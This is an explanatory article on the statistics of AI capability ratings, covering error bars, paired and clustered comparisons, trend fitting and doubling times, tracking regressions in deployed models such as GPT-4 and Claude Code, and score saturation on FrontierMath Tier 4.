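# Statistical analysis of AI capability ratings over time

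## How task results become a rating, and ratings a time series

Developers, buyers and governments want to know how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Testers usually measure a system's capability by running it on a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and condensing the results into one number, called a capability rating. This might be the percentage of tasks the system passed or its place on an index. New systems appear every few weeks, and an analyst who plots their ratings against their release dates has a time series. Its slope is the usual measure of the pace of progress, and extending the line gives a forecast.

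A chart of AI capability ratings over time depends on two estimates, the height of each point and the line through the points. Both have error, and the error in the points comes first.

### From pass or fail to an average

*scBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents analyse data on gene activity in single cells. It has 394 tasks and runs each system three times on every task. The results can differ even with the same prompt and data, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A grading program marks each run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a task's average is 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The system's rating is the mean of the 394 task averages.

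With other tasks of the same kind the mean would have come out a little differently. How much differently is the subject of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper that most later work on the question starts from. Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, was writing against the habit of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead. His device is to treat the tasks as a random draw from an imaginary, endless pool of similar tasks. The true value is the system's average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the gap between the estimate and that true value. For n unrelated tasks, each run once, with a share p of passes, it is

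SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A system that passes 100 of 200 tasks has a pass rate of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 43% to 57%, which is wide even with 200 tasks. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true pass rate 95% of the time.

The formula also needs a reasonably large number of tasks. A system that passes 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of exactly zero, even though 20 tasks are too few to establish its pass rate exactly. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these error bars are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many of the harder recent tests are that small.

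### What extra runs can and cannot remove

Luck enters the 3.5 points in two ways, through the choice of tasks and through the run. Miller separates them. If a tester runs each of n tasks K times,

variance of the mean ≈ (between-task variance)/n + (within-task variance)/(nK)

and the standard error is the square root of the total. Between-task variance measures how much the system's chance of success differs from one task to the next. Within-task variance measures how much its result on the same task changes from run to run. Extra runs shrink only the within-task part.

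For a system that passes half its tasks, the two variances add up to 0.25, but either one can make up any share of that total. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 200 tasks.

| The system's behaviour | 1 run per task | 3 runs | 6 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes or always fails any given task | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always passes a third, always fails a third, has even odds on the rest | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
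| Has chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Has even odds on every task | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

If a system always passes or always fails each task, rerunning the same 200 tasks will produce the same 100 passes every time. We can find out whether other tasks would have split the same way only by running more tasks.

Real systems are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR runs every task six times. If the model had an even chance of succeeding on each inconsistent task, six runs per task instead of one would reduce the standard error on 200 tasks with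 this mix from 3.5 percentage points to 3.0.

Repeated runs of one task should not be counted as separate tasks. Two hundred tasks at three runs each make 600 results, and putting 600 into the simple formula gives 2.0 points. That is correct for a system with even odds on every task, but far too small for one that gets the same result every time it repeats a task. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, avoids this error with a version of the bootstrap, a method that redraws the data at random many times and recomputes the result each time. The library redraws whole tasks with all their runs attached.

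Miller advises against trying to reduce randomness by changing a language model's "temperature", the setting that controls how freely it varies its wording. At zero, the model nearly always chooses the most likely word. On true-or-false questions where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging repeated answers to each question could have removed the original randomness, but it can't remove this added variance.

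Whether the error should include the between-task term depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions in its *New Report* of February 2026. Someone who reruns the same 200 tasks on a deployed system to find out whether it has changed is interested only in the fixed set, so the between-task term drops out and the error is much smaller. Estimating how good the system is at that type of work requires both terms. The two cases are easy to confuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, for error bars that reflect only the variation between runs.

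### Related tasks, and tests that two systems share

These calculations assume that the tasks are unrelated. Many benchmarks group them, with several questions on one passage or several bugs from one program, and a system that misreads a passage tends to miss all the questions on it. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five. If a system always passes or fails a group as a whole, the test has only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points. If results within a group instead have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 6.1 points.

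A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between related questions by adding to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of results within a group. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on existing tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had only about a thousand independent questions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that repeats each problem in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction has to be calculated from the results, because it can't be predicted from the number of questions.

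Comparing two systems on the same questions makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. Wang illustrates this with an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier, so the ten-point gap is more informative when both students take the same exam.

If systems A and B attempt the same 200 tasks and pass 106 and 94 of them respectively, A leads by 6 percentage points. An analyst who sees only the totals would combine the two standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²) and get 5.0 points, so the gap is well within chance. The task-level results might show that both systems pass 82 tasks, both fail another 82, A alone passes 24, and B alone passes 12. Only the 36 tasks on which they disagree carry information about the difference. In this paired comparison, the standard error of the mean task-by-task difference is 3.0 points,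 and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points, which just excludes zero.

Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half. Two models tested on separate sets of such problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. If both models are tested on the same problems, 8 points are enough, and averaging many answers per problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because the same problems are hard for similar models, so pairing cancels most of the between-task variance and leaves mainly run-to-run noise, which averaging reduces.

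Even so, detecting a small difference takes many questions. By Miller's calculation, a paired test with no run-to-run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the systems needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Comparing many systems also produces false positives. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, a 5% threshold would still flag nine or ten pairs as different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore extends Miller's paired and clustered standard errors to many models at once.

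These formulas leave out variance due to the scaffold, the software that gives an AI agent's language model tools and carries out its commands. Some models suit some scaffolds better than others. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, model and scaffold together, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. An infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, because more tasks do not reduce the uncertainty due to the scaffold.

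Published error bars usually leave out such things. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the real ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Why two points on a chart differ

A rating becomes a point on the chart when it gets a date, normally the system's release date rather than the test date. For example, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, released over roughly two years, on the same 615 questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%. The 95% interval is 62.0 to 65.9 for the oldest model and 85.8 to 88.7 for the newest, so noise cannot explain the overall rise. The last step, of 2.3 points, is small enough to need a paired test. The overall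 rise is 23.3 points with partial credit and 34.4 points when only complete answers count.

Ratings in a series can differ for three reasons, and keeping the questions fixed, as in this study, removes one of them. The times of a runner who covers the same five kilometres every Saturday can differ for all three reasons.

Measurement noise is the part of an AI rating that would change if the same system were run again or given other tasks of the same kind. Similarly, an athlete's times may vary by twenty seconds or so with the wind or a bad night's sleep, even though her fitness has not changed.

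Then she hires a coach, and her times begin to fall faster than before. Statisticians call a series non-stationary when the process that generates it changes over time, and here the runner has changed. AI ratings show non-stationarity of the systems when new releases are stronger or the pace of improvement shifts. A system can also change after its release while keeping its name. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine governments and the European Union warn evaluators that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance at reduced numerical precision or with a faulty configuration.

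A rating can change because the test has changed, just as a runner's times improve without her getting fitter if the organisers move the finish line a hundred metres closer. This is called non-stationarity of the test, and it is common in AI ratings. The company Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the benchmarks inside it, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimated its own scale from the underlying scores. METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks without re-estimating its models from before 2023, so its longest series joins measurements from the old tasks to measurements from the new ones.

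Human judges' standards can shift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked eighteen unaltered models on a platform where people compare two answers and may vote that both are bad. The share of such votes rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen, by an average of 1.40 points a month. Looked at separately, those seventeen models would have seemed to be getting worse. But when the paper subtracted the monthly change seen in pairs of *other* unaltered models, the average rise fell to 0.19 points, which means that most of the drift came from the voters.

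That correction works because the reference models stayed fixed. For task-based tests, the equivalent is to rerun some old systems whenever the test changes. The International Network recommends labelling every version of an evaluation so that each result can be traced to the exact version that produced it.

### Trend lines and doubling times

The standard way to draw a line through the points is least squares. The analyst assumes that

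rating = a + b × date + error

and chooses a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope b is the improvement per year.

Some ratings grow by multiplication. METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time, is the best-known example. If a quantity y starts at y₀ and doubles every T years, then y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), and taking logarithms gives

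ln y = ln y₀ + (ln 2 / T) × t

This is the equation of a straight line in t, so exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor. An analyst fits the line to the logarithms and uses its slope b to calculate the doubling time, T = ln 2 / b, or about 0.693/b.

Suppose four systems, released half a year apart, have invented time horizons of 10, 25, 90 and 200 minutes. A least-squares line through the natural logarithms has a slope of 2.05 a year, which means the time horizon grows by a factor of 7.8 a year and doubles every 4.1 months. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithms (this share is called R²). But with only four points, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 3.2 to 5.5 months. Any steeply rising series can easily produce an R² near 1, so a high R² does not by itself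 show that the growth rate is known precisely.

Half a year after the fourth system, the trend line reaches 10 hours. The confidence interval at that point, 4.8 to 21 hours, reflects uncertainty about the trend itself. The prediction interval, 3.9 to 26 hours, is wider because it also includes the scatter of individual systems around the trend. A forecast about the next release needs the prediction interval, and a reader who judges the forecast by the confidence interval will think it has failed more often than it has.

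Both ranges assume that the trend is straight and the errors are independent. When every system faces the same tasks, an unlucky choice of tasks affects many points together, so its effect does not average out along the line. The ordinary fit also ignores the error bars of the points. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR fitted its original trend to 15 leading models, treating each estimated horizon as the true one, and got an R² of 0.98. A good fit does not establish the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to METR's later data and finds that they match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

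### The frontier series

Most new systems are less capable than the best one already available. Many are small, cheap models, so a trend line through every release would mix progress in the best systems with changes in what companies choose to sell. Analysts therefore often keep only the frontier series, the systems that each beat every earlier system when released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits its main trend to such systems.

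Noise affects which models are listed as record-setters, and a different sample of tasks might have produced a different list. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes an index of AI capabilities, lists GPT-5 Pro as a record-setter in October 2025 with 150.3 points, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 two months earlier. But GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Claude Opus 5 missed the record in July 2026 by 0.9 points, with an interval almost six points wide.

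Selecting only record-setting systems also biases the series upwards, because a system is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. If ten equally good systems each have an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the highest score will be on average about 5.4 points above their common true level. The bias grows with the number of systems tested, so a year with more systems can look slightly better than one with fewer, even when real ability is the same.

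### The logistic curve and item response theory

Percentages can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because they must stay between 0 and 100. The usual substitute is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The probability is 50% at x = 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, 95% at 3 and 98% at 4. Raising x from 0 to 1 therefore adds 23 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3, so a system that improves at a constant rate in x will appear to slow down as its score approaches 100%. METR uses the logistic curve to relate a system's chance of success to the length of the task.

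Item response theory (IRT), developed for human exams, puts the test taker and the task on the same scale. In its common form, the probability that a system passes a task is the logistic curve evaluated at s × (ability − difficulty), where s measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. With s = 1, a system of ability 1 passes a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of passes and failures. Two systems that never attempted the same task can still be compared if other systems link their tests, which makes IRT attractive for long series in which old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them. NIST's statisticians fitted a related model to 22 language models and found that one science test's own difficulty labels had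 little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, an approach that underlies Epoch's index. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to fix both by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every s.

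## The same test repeated on one deployed model

The simplest series of capability ratings comes from giving one AI service the same test repeatedly. Because the questions never change, a lower score means either that the provider has altered something or that the score fell by chance. Users often suspect the provider, but checking that suspicion takes thousands of runs, even for a fall of three points.

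### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. At the time, OpenAI offered programmers two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and two of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers gave all four versions the same eight sets of tasks, which ranged in size from 50 programming problems to 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several places. Other sets included 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime, 340 medical exam questions and 1,506 questions from opinion surveys.

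Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number questions fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Other scores changed less or rose. GPT-4 slipped from 86.6% to 82.1% on the medical exam and gained a little on visual puzzles.

Chance can't explain the fall on prime numbers. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, and the fall was 33. The researchers also measured how much an unchanged model varies by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's, but 27% of answers differed between the March and June versions.

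The paper's first version, from July 2023, used only 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model can get a near-perfect score on such a test by always answering yes. They tried the same versions on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime, and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. In their view, neither version was testing for divisors, and the update had only switched the default guess.

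Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the programming result for a similar reason. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the automatic judge could not run it, and the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper did not show a loss of capability. They argued that a model acquires most of its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change how it responds to a given prompt.

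Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023. They added 500 composite numbers, which is where the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from, and their breakdown of the answers largely bears out the criticism:

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The two tests used different composites, which may explain why the 70.4% seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version called nearly everything prime. About two thirds of the composites in the revised paper's range are even or end in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. A model could produce roughly both results by recognising the obvious composites and guessing "prime" for the rest, so the 70.4% need not reflect real skill.

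The revision also reported scores on the programming problems after stripping out the formatting, and on this measure GPT-4 rose from 52% to 70%. With 50 problems, a rise of 18 points is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two samples as unrelated, so it is weak evidence that the June version wrote better code. The fall from 52% to 10% in the scores before stripping is about five standard errors, but it measures a change in formatting.

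Still, the change in behaviour caused practical problems. In March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the prime-number test by 24.4 points. In June the same instruction made almost no difference because the model didn't follow it, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters instead of 638. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken. A repeated test can detect changes like these quickly, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or has stopped using it in response to that prompt.

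### Anthropic's faults of 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic confirmed that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models had made its service worse. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A third fault, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

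Anthropic's evaluations missed all this while users were complaining. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted word doesn't always make it fail a test. It adds that the symptoms differed between hardware platforms and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

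A fault that affects a small share of requests can be hard to detect in an average score. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, then 16% in the worst hour after the company changed how it distributed traffic. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed (an invented figure), the average score would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in that hour. A run of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, much larger than the initial drop.

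Some users, however, were affected far more than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Their complaints could be accurate even when the overall score barely moved.

### How much an unchanged model varies

Before treating a lower score as a fault, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems, with the same prompt and settings. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by 3 percentage points or more, so a team that ran the test once before an update and once after could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the update.

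The usual standard error formula gives 3.0 points for this test, but the ten scores have a standard deviation of only 1.7. Every run used the same problems, so the scores varied only by run-to-run luck, which accounts for about 30% of the total variance implied by the formula.

A paired test counts only the problems that one run solved and the other didn't. Arnob's best run solved 129 problems and the worst solved 122. Suppose 13 problems were solved by only one of these two runs, ten by the best and three by the worst. If the model hasn't changed, each of the 13 is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to three occurs about 9% of the time. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the difference isn't statistically significant. In Arnob's experiment, a paired test found no significant difference between any two runs.

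### False alarms in daily tracking

After Anthropic's 2025 account, outsiders began to test its products daily. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one such project, by a group called MarginLab. Every day, MarginLab runs the latest release of Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. At a pass rate of 55%, one day's standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 7.0 percentage points, so an unchanged system could score anywhere from 41% to 69% on an ordinary day.

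Suppose a tracker raises an alarm whenever a day's score differs from the normal level at the 5% significance level. On any one day an unchanged system has a 5% chance of setting it off. Over 30 days the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

and over a year the tracker would raise about 18 of them.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown, who sells access to competing models, sets each model's baseline at the median of its first 14 days. The baseline for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was about 65%, and Brown reports a day at about 52% as a statistically significant fall. With 50 tasks a day, that 13-point gap is 1.9 standard errors. An unchanged system tested daily at the 5% level would set off four or five false alarms in 95 days. A week at 52%, or 350 runs, would be much better evidence because the result would be about five standard errors below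 the baseline.

Pooling the results of several days works better than setting a stricter threshold for each day. Dividing the 5% threshold by 30 keeps the chance of a false alarm in a month to about 5%, but a tester could then reliably detect only falls of about 28 points or more from one day's results. The table shows the smallest fall that a tester has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level when comparing one period with an earlier period of the same length. The last column assumes that random variation between runs makes up half of the total variance.

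| Length of each period | Runs per period | New tasks every day | Same 50 tasks every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 28 points | 20 points |
| 7 days | 350 | 10.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 5.1 points | 3.6 points |

In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, qwesr123 noted that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over a month. That significance is plausible, because against an equally long baseline, a fall of 4 points would be 2.2 standard errors even with new tasks every day, and more with fixed tasks. But a tracker that recalculates its monthly figure every morning has many chances to show a significant fall by luck, so the true rate of false alarms is above 5%. It is still well below the 79% expected from 30 independent tests, because successive monthly figures share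 most of their data.

Broken tasks may make a real fall in performance look smaller. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, and its automated review flagged 200 of them, or 27.4%, as broken. If a task's tests reject correct solutions, a system will fail it whether or not the system has got worse. If such tasks made up 27% of the sample, a 10-point fall on the other tasks would lower the overall score by about 7 points.

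### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have had the same problem for a century. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, introduced the control chart, which plots each new measurement against limits set well outside the usual variation. For a tracker with 50 tasks and a normal level of 55%, a lower limit set three standard errors below normal is 34%. If nothing changes, a score falls below that limit about once in 740 days. The chart detects a sudden collapse well but is slow to detect small, lasting falls, because it uses only one day's score at a time.

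A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence from day to day. The tester chooses a fall worth detecting, say 7 points, and subtracts half of it from each day's shortfall:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + 55 − today's score − 3.5)

Daily scores of 48%, 50%, 46% and 52% take the sum from 0 to 3.5, 5, 10.5 and then 10. A score of 60% the next day brings it back to 1.5. The tester raises an alarm when the sum passes 35 points, which is five daily standard errors. If scores vary only by chance, the sum keeps falling back towards zero, but a lasting fall in the scores raises it a little nearly every day.

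The average waiting times for an alarm, again with 50 tasks a day, are roughly these:

| Lasting fall in the pass rate | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 740 days | 930 days |
| 3.5 points | 160 days | 38 days |
| 7 points | 44 days | 10 days |
| 14 points | 6 days | 4 days |
| 21 points | 2 days | 3 days |

These figures assume that the days are independent and that the tester knows the normal level exactly. The second assumption is less reliable. A baseline from 50 tasks a day for 14 days has a standard error of 1.9 points. If it is 1.8 points too high, the error affects the cumulative sum in the same way as a small permanent fall, and the average wait for a false alarm drops from 930 days to about 140.

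### Choosing questions that respond to a change

Testers can also learn more from each run by choosing questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. A developer writing as NinjaHawk started a tracker called LiveNerf two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). He first asked the model 2,336 questions on science, mathematics and other subjects, four times each. For about 97% of them, all four answers were right or all four were wrong. He kept 78 questions with mixed results and has asked the same 78 every day since.

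Questions that the model answers correctly about half the time are more useful because of the shape of the logistic curve. A small loss of ability that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45% on one of these questions lowers it only from 95% to 94% on an easier one. Results on the easier question are less noisy, but detecting the loss there would still take four or five times as many runs.

NinjaHawk decided in advance to compare each later ten-day period with the first and to declare a change only at 99% confidence. The model scored 58.4% in the first period, 59.2% in the second and 57.1% in the third. Neither change from the first period exceeded its standard error of 1.8 points. He calculates that the design can reliably detect a fall of about 6.6 points and notes that it could have missed a smaller one.

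He also deliberately degraded the service to see whether the test could detect it. Claude has an "effort" setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Reducing effort from high to medium lowered accuracy by 4.2 points (±3.9), and reducing it to low lowered accuracy by 8.3 points (±4.5). Output length changed much more clearly, by 26% and 62% respectively. When he substituted the older Opus 5, he couldn't reliably tell the two models apart by accuracy, but the output was about 23% shorter. Tracking output length as well as accuracy may therefore make it possible to detect a cut in reasoning much earlier. Output length has stayed roughly stable in the daily runs.

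Selecting questions this way can pick out bad ones, because a bad question can make a model's answers inconsistent. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, he found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. He left the panel as it was, since changing the test halfway through would have spoiled the comparison.

### The Claude Code episode of spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, confirmed another decline, this time without a change to the model itself. The company traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, and it reversed this change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, and it fixed the bug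 on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew on 20 April.

A test that called the model directly, without Claude Code, would have found nothing wrong. Among the trackers that do use Claude Code, MarginLab installs each new release, so its scores reflect changes to the program as well as to the model. LiveNerf keeps one version with fixed settings, which isolates the model but would probably hide a new default or built-in instruction. An automated benchmark that runs its tasks without pausing for an hour would never trigger the idle-session bug.

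Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the instructions one at a time. A tracker with a 55% pass rate and new tasks every day would need about 4,300 runs before the change and 4,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. At 50 tasks a day, the runs after the change would take 86 days, but the instruction was in place for four.

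## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: percentage scores that run from floor to ceiling

A fault in a deployed model may lower its score by a few percentage points, but new releases can move the best score on a test much further. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers from their own fields. When Epoch launched it on 11 July 2025, the best system scored about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems.

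The table lists individual models with their release dates. Its last column gives the log-odds of each score, a transformation that stretches both ends of the percentage scale.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 | −2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | −1.9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | −1.5 |
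| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | −0.5 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 37 of 41 | +2.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | +3.7 |

The number of problems fell because Epoch revised the test in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, and scores exclude the two that Epoch has made public, which leaves 41. Astra's 97.6% is therefore 40 of 41, although 41 of 42 would round to the same figure. Fable 5's 90.2% confirms the total, since 37 of 41 gives that figure and no whole number out of 42 does.

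### The error bar near 100%

For 40 out of 41, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 92.8% to 102.3%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is too high. The Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids both faults. It calculates the standard error from each possible true pass rate p, instead of from the observed score, and keeps every p for which

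|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If Astra's true pass rate were 87.4%, the standard error on 41 problems would be 5.2 points, and a score of 97.6% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. So 87.4% is the lower end of the interval. The upper end is 99.6%.

Astra solved three more problems than Fable 5. In the most favourable case for Astra, it also solved everything Fable 5 solved, so their results differ on only three problems. If the models were equally good, the same one would solve all three 25% of the time, so this difference is too small to show that Astra is better. Under the same assumption, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model that scored 83.0% (about 34 of 41), is just large enough to distinguish them, because one of two equally good models would solve all six differing problems only 3% of the time. A future model can beat Astra by at most one problem.

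### Why a straight line does not fit

A straight line through the first and last scores in the table rises by 6.7 points a month. It would have passed 100% eleven days after Astra's release, and three weeks before the launch of Tier 4 it would have been below zero. To avoid this, analysts often transform the score first:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Converting scores to log-odds undoes the logistic curve. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 5% has log-odds of ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.9. Astra solved 40 problems for each one it failed, so its log-odds are ln 40, or +3.7. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds because the calculation would require dividing by zero, and 0% has no finite log-odds either.

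A small gain in log-odds changes the score by p(1 − p) times that gain, so the score moves most near 50%. A gain of 0.1 adds about 2.5 points to a score of 50%, but only 0.5 points at 5% and 0.2 at 97.6%. This relation is exact when all the problems are equally hard for AI. With a mixture of easy and hard problems, the S-shaped curve is wider but still flattens at both ends.

The log-odds transformation also magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a set of 41 problems, solving one more adds about 0.1 to the log-odds when the score is near 50%, but going from 39 to 40 adds 0.7. The 95% interval for Astra's log-odds runs from +1.9 to +5.4.

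Log-odds are undefined at 100%, so some analysts add half a success and half a failure before they take the logarithm. A score of 41 out of 41 then has log-odds of 4.4, while 410 out of 410 has 6.7, so the result depends on the length of the test. A better method is to fit a logistic curve directly to the numbers of problems solved and failed. A perfect score then counts as evidence of high ability without being assigned a particular value.

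### How the scale changes the apparent speed

The choice of scale affects whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down:

| Period | Length | Percentage points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 8 months | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| March to June 2026 | 3 months | 17.6 | 0.91 |
| June to September 2026 | 3 months | 2.4 | 0.49 |

Progress was slowest in the last period when measured in percentage points, but faster than in the first period when measured in log-odds. The speedup is even larger in the share of unsolved problems, which fell by a third over the first eight months and by three quarters over the last three. All three descriptions are correct, and the scores alone can't show which scale measures ability in equal steps.

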